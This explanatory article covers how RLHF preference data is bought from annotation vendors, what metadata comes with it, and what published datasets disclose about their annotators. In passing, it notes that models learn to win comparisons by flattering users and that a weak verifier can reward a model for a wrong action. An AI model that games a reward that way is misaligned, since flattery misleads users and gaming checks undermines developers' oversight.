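# How preference datasets are documented: what AI developers learn from annotation vendors

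## What is a preference dataset, and who produces it?

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more answers from an AI model and a judgment of which answer is better. Developers, the companies and research groups that train AI models, use these datasets to make a model more likely to give answers people prefer. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped give OpenAI's ChatGPT its conversational manner. The judgments come from annotators, people who are paid to compare, rate or write answers. Large developers buy much of this work from annotation vendors, companies that recruit and manage annotators and sell the labelled data.

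Vendors and developers mostly keep their contracts confidential. Outsiders learn about the trade largely from workers who talk to journalists despite non-disclosure agreements, from short statements by developers, and from the occasional buyer who writes about it. One such buyer is Nathan Lambert, who commissioned human data while at the AI company Hugging Face. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he counts the careful collection of preference data among the most opaque parts of the process.

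### From one prompt to a changed model

Suppose a user asks whether an elderly neighbour needs to see a doctor. The neighbour takes blood thinners and fell and hit her head this morning, but she feels fine. The developer's model produces two answers. Answer A advises taking her to a hospital today, because blood thinners make bleeding inside the skull more likely and the bleeding may cause no symptoms at first. Answer B is longer and warmer, and recommends rest and a call to the doctor if she becomes dizzy. An annotator reads both and picks A.

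The resulting record can be very small. *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, Google Cloud's guide for customers who want to adapt Google's models, describes a record with a prompt, two responses and a mark showing which response won. Annotators often supply more than this. In Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, they used an eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. The researchers still reduced each rating to a win or loss before training on it, which Lambert notes is common practice. A win is only relative, because both responses may be wrong and the annotator then picks the less wrong one.

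Next the developer trains a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, the score r. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and adding ten points to both answers changes nothing.

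Say the untrained reward model has a weakness for long, warm answers, and starts with r(A) = 0.5 and r(B) = 1.5. The gap is −1, so the formula gives A a 27% chance of winning. But the annotator chose A. Training now raises r(A) and lowers r(B), and the size of the push equals one minus the probability that the formula had given to the actual choice, here 0.73. If the two scores were free to move on their own, one full step would take r(A) to 1.23 and r(B) to 0.77, and the chance of A winning to 61%. Had the annotator picked B, as the reward model predicted, the push would have been only 0.27, and A's chance would have dropped to 18%. (Real training takes much smaller steps, and it adjusts the weights inside the reward model, so one record also shifts the scores of other answers that resemble A or B.)

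After training on many thousands of records, the reward model can score answers that no annotator has read. The developer has the main model write new answers, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and adjust the main model directly on the pairs, usually using the same formula. With either approach, the neighbour's case makes the model slightly more likely to tell people to go to hospital.

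### What the formula leaves out

The formula has no term for the annotator, the instructions, the time allowed, the pay or the screen layout, so a nurse's choice counts the same as a bored student's.

Suppose 100 annotators judge the two answers about the neighbour, and 73 pick B while 27 pick A. The best-fitting scores put B ahead by about 1, since the logarithm of 73/27 is 0.99. The scores would be the same whether all 100 annotators found the choice close and leaned towards the kinder answer, or the 27 who chose A all had medical training and the other 73 did not know what blood thinners do. In the second case, a developer would want to follow the minority but could not tell this from the recorded choices.

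*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) describes the general form of the problem. It uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects the feedback but is missing from the training data, and proves that standard preference learning combines judgments across hidden contexts by a voting rule known as the Borda count. This rule roughly ranks answers by how often they beat the alternatives, regardless of how much is at stake in each win. Suppose B's warmth is worth one unit to each of the 73, and A's safety is worth ten units to each of the 27. A has the larger total benefit, 270 to 73, but B ranks higher because it wins more often. The proof also implies that annotators who want to steer the model have a reason to misreport their preferences.

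In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert lists many things that affect a preference score, including helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface used for the comparison. The developer optimises hard against that single score. If it knows who made the choices and under which rules, it can at least split the data by those factors and look for differences instead of guessing.

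### The people and companies in between

The developer decides what behaviour it wants and, in the simplest arrangement, supplies the model whose answers the annotators compare. Lambert advises buyers to collect comparisons on answers from the model in training or a closely related one, because models write differently and preferences about one model's answers transfer poorly to another. The developer and vendor also agree on the annotation guidelines, the written instructions for judging answers. For the neighbour's question, the guidelines might put medical safety above friendliness, or might not cover the conflict. Outsiders seldom see such documents. OpenAI published the guidelines for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022 and later deleted them, but Lambert recovered a copy.

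The vendor finds the annotators, trains them, hands out the work and checks it. The best-known vendors, Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, are American. Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment business that used AI to interview software engineers, and it still screens applicants that way. According to a financial document obtained by The Information, a technology news site, Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. Roughly two thirds of revenue goes to the contractors, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese summary of that story. The rest has to cover the work of recruiting and managing them and checking what they produce.

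Annotator calibration is the training and test rounds that teach annotators to apply the guidelines in the same way. (It is unrelated to the calibration of probabilities.) Vendors or developers also test annotators with gold tasks, which have answers fixed in advance and are hidden among the ordinary tasks. An annotator who keeps failing gold tasks may need retraining or may lose the job, so whoever sets the gold answers strongly influences what counts as good judgment.

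A vendor may get its workers from a subcontractor. Dzieza and Field's *Feeding the machine* (The Verge, 2025) reports that Scale asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers in early 2024. A developer that bought coding data from Scale could therefore have received the work of people recruited and screened by Mercor. Mercor later sold to developers directly, but it also gets workers through other recruiters. One copywriter came to Mercor through an advertisement by Crossing Hurdles, according to *You Could Be Next*, a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine that 凤凰网 published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

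A reviewer usually checks the annotator's finished tasks before the file is delivered, sends some back and may correct others. Reviewers are often contractors too. Longreads excerpted an account by a screenwriter named Fowler, who worked on seven projects for four platforms between February and April 2026. Fowler describes queuing on a round-the-clock video call to discuss a task with a reviewer. Such a conversation can change a judgment, and the file may record only the final version.

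For that reason it matters whether a dataset keeps individual labels, which record each annotator's judgment, or only one merged label per item. If three people judge the neighbour's question and two pick A, the merged label is A and doesn't show that the third person disagreed. With individual labels, a buyer can see the split and calculate inter-annotator agreement, which measures how often different people judge the same item alike.

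Annotators make the judgments that a preference dataset is built from, but they often know the least about what those judgments are for. The workers in *You Could Be Next* knew their projects by code names and the developer only as "the client". One Mercor agreement let them describe the job only in general terms, as lending expertise in some field to a leading AI lab.

### What developers buy in late 2026

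Pairwise comparison was the main kind of annotation work when chatbots took off. It is less central now, but developers still use it. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Google (2026) lists human-preference data in a training-data summary for its Gemini models, along with instruction examples and reinforcement learning data, and the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* from Google DeepMind has the same list. Neither company gives amounts in these passages. Edwin Chen, who founded Surge, told Dzieza and Field that demand for older kinds of data is still growing, along with demand for newer kinds. Chen sells both, so his claim calls for some caution, but it is consistent with what the developers publish.

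Some comparisons now come from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human annotator and picks the better answer by following the developer's instructions. Sometimes a few lines of code are enough, for example to check which of two poems starts every sentence with the letter g, as the prompt required. Lambert writes that many teams new to RLHF skip human data altogether because collecting it is slow and expensive. Any percentage in circulation for the leading models is a guess, because the balance between human and AI preferences is unknown outside the companies.

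The larger change is that developers now pay professionals to write rubrics. Dzieza and Field explain that a comparison is a crude signal, and that models learn easy ways to win it, such as telling users they have made an excellent point. A rubric is instead a list of criteria, sometimes weighted, that a person or a model uses to score an answer. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) likens writing rubrics to designing a bar exam. In an example OpenAI released about an unresponsive neighbour, an answer earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria. A single rubric can take ten hours or more to write. People in the industry told Dzieza and Field that labs order tens to hundreds of thousands of them per training run.

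Developers also buy whole tasks. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes a typical purchase as a task, an environment and a verifier. The task might be to arrange the boss's trip to Shanghai after a one-line request. The environment is a sandbox with a working mailbox, calendar and booking system, where the model can fail and start again. The verifier scores how well the model did. Where no simple check exists, experts write a rubric, with forty or fifty items for some tasks and more than a hundred for others. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds such environments (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

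Pay has risen with the demand for expertise. In January, Fortune (2026) found Mercor advertising rates from $10 an hour for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts, and paying contractors about $2 million a day. By August, Mercor was paying more than $4 million a day to 30,000 people, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). In October, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

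The annotator's identity still matters when the criteria are explicit, because somebody chose the criteria and their weights. In the example of the neighbour on blood thinners, a doctor might write a rubric that gives 5 points for sending her to hospital, 3 for explaining why and 2 for a warm tone. Answer A meets the first two criteria and scores 8, while answer B meets only the third and scores 2. A customer-service specialist might weight the same criteria 2, 2 and 6, and then B wins by 6 to 4. The developer learns more from seeing the weights than from a bare choice between the answers, but it can't tell from them whether the rubric's author had any medical training or had instructions to favour tone.

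Several people may also be involved in the work behind a rubric. Among the more than 30 workers interviewed for *You Could Be Next*, some wrote rubrics, some graded other people's rubrics, some applied rubrics to chatbot answers, and some wrote the ideal answer that a rubric describes. The industry calls that ideal answer a "golden output". It serves as training material, unlike a gold task, which tests the annotator.

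People write verifiers too, and a check that an email was sent will reward a model that sent it to the wrong person, unless whoever wrote it anticipated that mistake. For AI feedback, the relevant questions are which model did the judging, what instructions it had, and which human preferences shaped it.

A buyer may not know which of these products it has received. A second Huxiu (虎嗅网) article, *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), describes a Chinese order worth 5 million yuan that passed through layers of subcontractors until only 1.5 to 3 yuan was left for each item. Workers labelled the first 5% carefully, and the rest was padding. The article names synthetic data as a common filler in such orders, so a developer that pays for human expertise can end up training on the output of someone else's model.

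## What does a developer receive when it buys preference data?

Lambert describes how a developer buys preference data, from first contacting a vendor to receiving the last batch. This is one practitioner's account of a fast-moving market, and he warns that large contracts can look quite different. Vendors' technical manuals and one developer's standard terms for suppliers cover some of what he leaves out.

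### The purchase, step by step

The developer first has to find a vendor, which Lambert compares to getting scarce Nvidia chips because both depend on whom you know. Vendors can organise only a limited number of good annotators at once, so they favour customers with large budgets or famous names, and a newcomer may have to wait. Vendors often discount the first batches to win the account. A small developer starts with little bargaining power, which probably limits what it can demand to know about the workforce.

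Default contract terms often forbid the buyer from releasing the data openly, and Lambert says this restriction tends to be in the fine print. A team that wants outsiders to study its dataset has to get that clause removed before signing. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers released all of its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. Contract terms may be one reason, though cost and competition could explain much of this on their own.

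After signing, the developer and the vendor agree on dates and on the instructions, which are long documents full of priorities and corner cases. For sought-after subjects such as mathematics and coding, the vendor fixes the schedule weeks ahead, and a developer that decides halfway through to collect the data later can't always move its slot. The developer also needs its training and evaluation systems ready on the first day so that it can test each batch quickly and tell the vendor what to change.

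Lambert's example is a smaller contract, worth roughly $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Calibration continues in the first weeks, as the developer examines each batch and the two sides narrow down the goals and the method. By week four or five, the developer hopes to see the data improving its model, and it expects the most useful data towards the end. But a team with little RLHF experience may see no gain on its tests, in which case it has to spend the last weeks collecting comparisons on answers from a model it has little confidence in.

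Lambert says buyers should expect to discard a larger share of the first batches than of later ones because of poor quality, but he gives no rate. If the six batches cost the same, each costs about $83,000, and a team that discards the first two has spent about $167,000 on data it never trains on. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model, and he treats this as a normal cost of the business.

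The calibration weeks also affect the data the developer keeps. Suppose the developer reads the first batch and finds that annotators choose the warm answer for questions like the one about the neighbour on blood thinners. It amends the guidelines to put medical safety first, and in the second batch the same annotators choose the urgent answer. If the developer merges the two batches, the reward model learns a blend of the old and new guidelines. To separate the labels, the developer needs to know which version of the guidelines applied to each one.

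### What arrives with each label

Scale AI's *RLHF*, a page in the company's technical documentation, includes a sample of the data a customer can download. In that format, the record for the neighbour's question would contain the question, both answers, and an identifier for the model that wrote each one. Each answer would have separate scores for qualities the project can choose, such as truthfulness and tone. The record would also contain the winning answer, a number for the strength of the preference, and a written justification. If the annotator also rewrote an answer, the record would include the new version.

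The justification may be the most useful of these fields. If an annotator writes that both answers are medically sound and B is friendlier, the developer can see that the annotator missed the danger, even without knowing anything about the annotator's training. But annotators write justifications for a reviewer after they have chosen, so even a fluent justification may not give the real reason for the choice.

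The timestamps don't reliably show how long an annotator worked. In Scale's sample, the system created the task at 08:31 one morning and marked it as complete at 04:00 the next, nineteen and a half hours later. Comparing two short answers doesn't take that long, so most of that must be waiting time. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online jobs, gets closer to the working time. Its *Retrieving results* describes separate times for when a worker accepts a task and when they submit it, and warns that the worker may have stepped away in between.

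Scale AI's *Get a Task* lists all the standard fields. Only the task number, project, creation time and status are compulsory. The list has no field for the annotator's identity or qualifications, the version of the guidelines, or the annotator's results on gold tasks, though it has optional fields for the name of the model that wrote each answer and for its temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's writing is.

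A developer could ask Scale to put more into the metadata field, which accepts anything but is empty in the examples in Scale AI's *Task*. The developer can also use the batch number to work out which guidelines applied to each batch, if it changes them only between batches and keeps its own log of the changes.

The delivery as a whole comes with very little description. Scale AI's *Get Tasks in a Delivery* lists its fields as an identifier, a name, the number of tasks, the time and the project. Another Scale AI endpoint returns the finished work with a delivery number and a time. Any report on quality or the workforce arrives separately from the data.

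Other companies do identify the worker. Prolific, which recruits people for academic studies as well as AI work, requires a participant number with every response (*Get Batch Responses*). Mechanical Turk returns a worker number, and iMerit, another labelling company, lets users of its interface filter tasks by the assigned person's email address.

Even an arbitrary worker number is useful to the buyer because it shows which labels came from the same person. Suppose most annotators pick the longer answer in about 60 of every 100 pairs, and one person picks it in 95. With worker numbers, the developer can find that person's labels and decide whether to drop them. Without the numbers, those choices only raise the average slightly. The developer still can't tell from the number whether the person is a nurse, and Prolific's sample record adds only the type of device and the country.

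Scale's documentation doesn't explain why Scale leaves out a number for each annotator. The reason may be commercial, since a vendor that names its best people makes it easier for a customer to hire them directly. Mercor also began selling to developers itself after supplying Scale with engineers. Another possible reason is privacy. A random number for each annotator would largely avoid both problems, so a buyer could reasonably ask for one.

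Whether the buyer gets individual labels depends first on how many it orders. Revelo, which sells labelled code, lets the customer set how many responses each task needs, and its sample task requires five. A Surge AI code sample assigns three workers to each task. Scale defines a task as one contributor's unit of work, so a customer that wanted three opinions would presumably receive three tasks. With only the standard fields, the customer couldn't check that three different people had done them.

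### The instructions behind the labels

Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a template for customers, tells annotators to rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order, and to explain any trade-offs. In its example, response A is more accurate but could be somewhat harmful, and response B is less accurate but safer. The annotator ranks A first. If another developer put harmlessness at the top, the same annotator should rank B first. The two records would contradict each other, although both annotations were correct.

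The developer should at least have the main instructions, since it agreed to them. Some data formats also include them. Revelo stores the instruction text with each task, and Scale's format can include the wording of each question and the possible answers. However, a short question about formatting problems contains much less than the full guidelines, and neither format has a standard place for the clarifications annotators receive while they work.

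In one version of Mercor's template, the annotators also write the prompts, on topics from their own field. Lambert mentions an open question, which he credits to the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers. Someone who puts their own opinion into a prompt may prefer the answer that flatters that opinion. In Scale's sample record, the source of the prompt is just "user", so a buyer couldn't tell from it whether the person who judged the answers also wrote the prompt.

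### Checks before and after delivery

Vendors know much more about each label than these records contain. Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026), a company blog post, describes AI agents that compare every annotation with the project's rules, while human experts handle the difficult cases. Other tools estimate the likelihood that a language model wrote the text, look for suspicious patterns in how the annotator uses the site, and filter out gibberish. Another model matches people to projects by their background, skills and earlier work on Outlier, Scale's platform for annotators.

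Many of these checks produce information that a buyer would want. If Scale's software estimates a 40% chance that a chatbot wrote a justification, the developer might prefer to leave that record out, but the standard format has no field for the estimate. Scale does combine several measures, including the variety and difficulty of the tasks, into a score meant to predict how much a dataset will improve a model. It issues the score through reports and monitoring systems, but the post doesn't make clear how much of the underlying detail customers see.

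Scale also claims in the post that AI labs accept 97% of its data on the first pass. This is a marketing figure, and its meaning depends on how carefully the labs check the data. If a lab reads 50 random tasks from a large batch in which 2% are bad, it has about a 36% chance of finding no bad tasks (0.98^50). Reading the tasks also won't reveal that an annotator pasted in a good answer from a chatbot.

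Buyers can also do their own checks. Scale AI's *Pro*, documentation for a different Scale product, describes a tool for auditing a random sample of finished tasks. The customer can approve, correct or reject a task, and the system adds the verdict, the comments and the earlier response to the record. These fields cover only the customer's review, not any changes Scale's reviewers made before delivery. When the customer corrects a task, the customer's staff produce the final label. Scale doesn't redo every rejected task.

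Gold tasks can work in a similar way. A guide from Surge AI explains that customers can set their own gold tasks and see workers' results on the platform's analytics pages. The guide's example is a film review project, and a large order from an AI lab may run differently. A customer that writes the gold answers knows what the test measures, but if the vendor writes them, the customer depends on the vendor to share both the answers and the results.

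### What one developer asks of its suppliers

Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024) gives some idea of what a large developer can demand. These are general terms for companies that sell services to Anthropic, but Anthropic evidently had annotation vendors in mind too, because one clause requires suppliers of crowd work to meet minimum standards for workers' wellbeing. The specifications for a labelling job would be in a separate statement of work, which can override the general terms if it expressly refers to them.

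Anthropic may inspect the services and deliverables before it accepts them, and it pays only for what it accepts. The supplier promises professional-quality work that meets the specifications, done by people with "the requisite skills, experience, and qualifications". It must also make reasonable efforts to comply with Anthropic's due diligence, which includes providing information on request, but no clause requires it to list the workers' qualifications unprompted.

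If the promise about skills turns out to be false, neither side is liable for more than the value of the contract or for indirect losses, except in cases of fraud and a few others. A developer that trained an expensive model on bad labels could probably not recover the cost of retraining it, so it has good reason to find out about the annotators beforehand.

The "Records and Audit Rights" clause requires the supplier to keep complete and accurate records relating to the agreement, but it lets Anthropic examine only the deliverables, meaning the work product Anthropic receives. Suppose a supplier tests 400 applicants for a medical project and accepts 60. The test scores are not deliverables unless the supplier hands them over, so this clause gives Anthropic no right to see them. Anthropic could still ask for the scores during due diligence or require them in the statement of work.

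An attachment on security also requires suppliers to log access to protected information on their own systems. They must record the user name, the time, the action and the item concerned, and keep the logs for at least 90 days, after which they may delete them. Protected information includes all deliverables, because they count as confidential. So the vendor's logs could in principle show which account opened and edited each comparison, even if the delivered file doesn't.

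Other evidence may disappear when the contract ends and the vendor has to return and destroy the intellectual property it created for the job. It isn't clear whether this includes rejected comparisons, so Anthropic might get copies, or the vendor might keep the only copies or throw them away.

Under the terms, a supplier needs Anthropic's written consent to subcontract and remains liable for everything the subcontractor does. It also needs consent to enable AI integrations, which would probably include automated checks like Scale's. If suppliers comply, Anthropic should know which other companies work on its data and whether AI models help to process it.

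Anthropic would learn less about pay. The supplier hires, instructs and manages its workers and decides what they earn, and the agreement specifies that any rates it states are not wage rates. An invoice for $90 an hour therefore doesn't show what the annotator earned. Mercor pays workers two thirds on average, which would be $60, but the share on any one project could be far from that. The supplier also has to defend Anthropic against workers' claims that Anthropic is their employer. That gives Anthropic a legal reason to keep its distance from the workforce, although the terms don't present it that way.

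The supplier may not name Anthropic as a customer, and neither side may make a public statement about the agreement without the other's written approval. Anthropic owns the finished data, so these terms leave it free to publish a dataset, unlike the vendors' default terms that Lambert warns about. The limits on releasing data therefore depend partly on whose standard contract the two sides sign. But anything the supplier developed before or outside the job, perhaps including its screening tests and scoring software, remains the supplier's confidential information, so Anthropic could know exactly how a vendor selects its annotators and not be free to disclose it.

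### What is delivered, held back or lost

In the table below, "documented" means Lambert's account, Anthropic's terms or at least one vendor's published material describes the item. "Inferred" means the item follows from how the work is organised or from gaps in the standard formats. A particular contract may give the buyer more.

| Subject | Usually delivered | Held by the vendor | Probably never recorded |
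|---|---|---|---|
| Population | A worker number from Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, but no standard field for one at Scale AI (documented) | Annotators' backgrounds, skills and earlier work (documented) | Which suitable people saw the job and ignored it (inferred) |
| Screening | A general promise that workers are qualified, as in the terms of Anthropic (documented) | Test scores and rejected applicants (inferred) | Whether an applicant had help with the test (inferred) |
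| Calibration | The early batches, from which the buyer can judge progress (documented) | Training materials and each annotator's practice results (inferred) | How annotators privately settled rules they found unclear (inferred) |
| Guideline versions | The agreed instructions, sometimes stored with each task (documented) | Later clarifications to annotators and their dates (inferred) | Advice that reviewers gave aloud (inferred) |
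| Gold-task results | Results on the buyer's own gold tasks, on the platform of Surge AI (documented) | Results on gold tasks that the vendor set (inferred) | Whether annotators recognised the gold tasks and took more care (inferred) |
| Rejected work | Tasks that the buyer rejected, with its comments (documented) | Tasks that the vendor removed before delivery (inferred) | Choices that annotators changed before they submitted (inferred) |
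| Pay | The price of the service (documented) | What each annotator earned (inferred) | Unpaid time spent reading instructions or waiting for tasks (inferred) |

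## What do published preference datasets say about how they were made?

Contract terms and vendors' manuals show what information a developer could get from its vendors. A few developers have also published accounts of how they collected particular datasets. These accounts show what the developers learned, or at least what they chose to disclose.

In 2022, OpenAI described how it made the InstructGPT data but did not release the data. The same year, Anthropic released HH-RLHF ("HH" for "helpful and harmless"), the comparisons used to train an early version of its assistant. Meta trained Llama 2 on more than a million comparisons and published some of its instructions to annotators, but none of the comparisons. Nvidia bought the annotations for HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3-Preference (HelpSteer3 for short) and released both datasets publicly. UltraFeedback is also public, but its labels come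 from OpenAI's GPT-4 rather than from people.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose their annotators

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes a team of about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired on the freelance site Upwork and through Scale AI. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels. Applicants also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded out of 7. OpenAI wanted a team that could cover many cultural groups but couldn't, for legal reasons, hire people by demographic category, so it asked applicants for which topics and groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement with the researchers and 6 out of 7 for the writing, though the final choice was a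 matter of judgment.

The labelers OpenAI selected ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The reward model's training set had about 33,000 prompts. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons, so most have no second label to compare with the first.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic invited experienced American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to chat with a model. At each turn, the worker picked one of two possible replies, and the conversation continued from there. About 20 workers soon accounted for roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations and kept the people who wrote well and varied their topics, assuming that good writers would also judge answers well. These workers and others from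 Upwork formed a group of about 30 regulars.

The researchers did not filter workers by agreement. When they checked afterwards, they and the workers had picked the same answer about 63% of the time, which the researchers call poor. OpenAI's labelers agreed about 73% of the time, but with one another rather than with researchers, so the two figures don't show which team did better work.

Bai and colleagues say they mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, but they gave more guidance than this suggests. Workers saw basic instructions when they opened the task and could read a longer page of examples. Regular workers also had a Slack channel, where the researchers gave daily guidance and discussed difficult cases. The researchers instructed workers never to reward invented facts, and said that on sensitive questions the model should be humbler and encourage people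 to seek expert advice. Both answers about the neighbour on blood thinners mention medical help, so a worker following these rules would still have had to decide how urgently the neighbour needed it.

Whether Anthropic should have filtered by agreement depends on what it wanted its annotators for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supply independent evidence about the facts or about what a community believes, or have some authority to decide how a model behaves because they represent the public. OpenAI's entry test fits the first role well, since applicants passed by judging as the researchers did. Anthropic hoped for the "wisdom of the crowd", which is closer to the second. Coyne argues that if annotators are there to show what a varied public thinks, there is no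 particular reason to expect them to agree. But a small group of mostly American regulars is a weak sample of any public, so this is only a partial defence of not filtering.

Even when a paper publishes its instructions, readers may not learn what annotators did. The InstructGPT paper includes an excerpt from the instructions for the final evaluation of the models, which required labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. When labeling the training data, the same team had to put helpfulness first. Ouyang and colleagues explain this in the text and add that they revised the instructions during the project, but a reader with only the excerpt wouldn't know either fact and could get the training priorities backwards.

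### Who the annotators were

OpenAI sent its labelers a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. Ten of them (52.6%) described themselves as Southeast Asian, and about three gave their nationality as American. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), an audit of what developers disclose, reports this as a workforce based mainly in Southeast Asia (53%) and the United States (17%). But the first figure is for ethnicity and the second for nationality, and fewer than half the team answered. Ouyang and colleagues do say that most of their labelers lived in those two regions, so the audit's general picture is right, but its percentages are much less certain than they appear.

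Anthropic's larger survey covers 115 workers from the general pool and 28 regulars, and reports their gender, sexual orientation, age, ethnicity, education and disabilities. White workers made up 82% of the general group and 68% of the regulars. Each worker counts equally in these percentages, though some produced far more data than others. If 20 workers supply 80% of 100,000 comparisons, each of them makes 4,000 choices on average, while an occasional worker may make a few dozen. Because the replies were anonymous, nobody can reweight them by the number of choices each person made.

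*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) breaks down annotators by country for each part of the HelpSteer3 dataset. In the general part, 85% of the annotators came from the United States, Britain and Canada. In the coding part, the largest groups came from the United States (25%), India (20%) and Egypt (15%). This helps a developer understand whose coding preferences it is training on, but the breakdown again counts annotators instead of labels, and it doesn't include age, gender or education.

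The paper also slightly overcounts the annotators' countries. It reports 77 countries and regions, which matches the number of country codes in the table, but the table lists Britain as both GB and UK and Greece as both GR and EL, so the true number is at most 75. The duplicates probably come from joining lists that used different codes. They don't affect a model trained on the data, but they suggest that Nvidia passed on its suppliers' records largely unchanged.

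For PRISM, released in 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, had each of them complete a survey, and then asked them to talk to AI models and rate the replies. The public data uses an arbitrary number for each person to link their ratings to their survey answers, so researchers can study differences between groups of annotators, which was the purpose of the project. None of the developers' datasets described here includes this link.

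### What Nvidia found out from its vendors

Nvidia's papers come closest to describing an ordinary purchase from a vendor. For the first dataset in the series, *HelpSteer* (2023), Scale AI supplied about 200 American annotators, who took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. Scale's staff then reviewed every annotation at least twice. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports largely the same screening, but with about 1,000 annotators. Annotators scored each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, rather than choosing between two answers.

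At least three people scored each answer, and Scale added two more if the first three disagreed strongly about helpfulness. Nvidia kept the three sets of scores that were closest together. Early agreement was low, so Nvidia and Scale clarified the guidelines on points such as whether a judgment of coherence should take earlier turns of the conversation into account. Scale also removed work by annotators whom it considered untrustworthy or who often disagreed with others. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706, and then to 0.791 after a last round of filtering. (These are values of Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.)

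Nvidia and Scale left about half of all the annotations out of the final HelpSteer2 dataset. It contains 21,362 scored answers with three sets of scores each, so they kept about 64,000 sets and dropped a similar number. Few datasets come with this much information about rejected work, but it doesn't show how many annotations they dropped because someone was careless and how many because someone held an unusual opinion. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some disagreement is a matter of taste, and give this as a reason for not making the filter stricter.

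HelpSteer3 returned to comparisons, scored from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). It has 40,476 comparisons and used more than 6,400 annotators. Scale AI supplied annotators for general, scientific and coding tasks, and Translated, a translation company, supplied them for tasks in 13 languages other than English. Annotators needed a relevant degree for scientific tasks, experience as a software engineer for coding tasks, and fluency in the language for multilingual tasks.

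Suppose five people compare two short stories and give scores of −3, −2, +1, +2 and +2. The filter keeps the three scores closest together, +1, +2 and +2, and drops the two from people who clearly preferred the first story. The average of the remaining scores rounds to +2, so the dataset records that the second story is better. The two people whose scores were dropped may have misread the prompt, or they may have been the only ones who noticed that the second story was copied from a famous author. The public file includes the individual scores the filter kept and the annotators' reasons for them, but not the scores it removed.

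Wang and colleagues name the vendor that handled each part of the dataset, which let them spot a difference between the two. Scale's annotators mostly judged one answer "better", while Translated's more often said "slightly better" or ended up near a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale trains its annotators, openly or not, to give stronger judgments. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection, may have been easier, so the models' answers differed less. Giving both vendors the same prompts would help separate the two explanations. A developer that uses preference strength in training would want to know which is right, since it could otherwise mistake a vendor's rating habits for a real difference in quality.

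The HelpSteer3 paper includes several pages of annotation guidelines, which also show a gap in the data. Annotators had to flag any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, and they did not rate the tasks they flagged. An annotator who followed the rules would have skipped the question about the neighbour on blood thinners. HelpSteer3 should contain very little direct evidence of how to answer such questions, even though many of its annotators held science degrees. It's much quicker for a developer to learn this from the rule than by searching 40,000 conversations for medical questions.

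### Llama 2 and the habit of saying less

Meta published less than Nvidia about a much larger collection. Wang and colleagues complain in the HelpSteer2 paper that for Llama 2, Meta disclosed only that it had used over a million comparisons. This is a little unfair, because *Llama 2* (2023) has an appendix on annotation. Meta told the people who wrote model answers to be informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless, and to put harmlessness first if a prompt could lead to a problematic answer. OpenAI's labelers were told to put helpfulness first when they produced training data for InstructGPT. Even so, *Decoding Alignment* found no information about the number of Meta's annotators or their demographics.

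*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) mostly refers back to Llama 2 for the annotation process, but it reports one important change. After choosing the better of two answers, annotators could improve it, and Meta then ranked the edited version above both originals. Some of the winning answers in the Llama 3 data are therefore partly the annotators' writing. Meta collected new comparisons in each of six rounds and gave annotators feedback on their work, so the standard they applied may have shifted, as it did for InstructGPT.

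### When a model does the labelling

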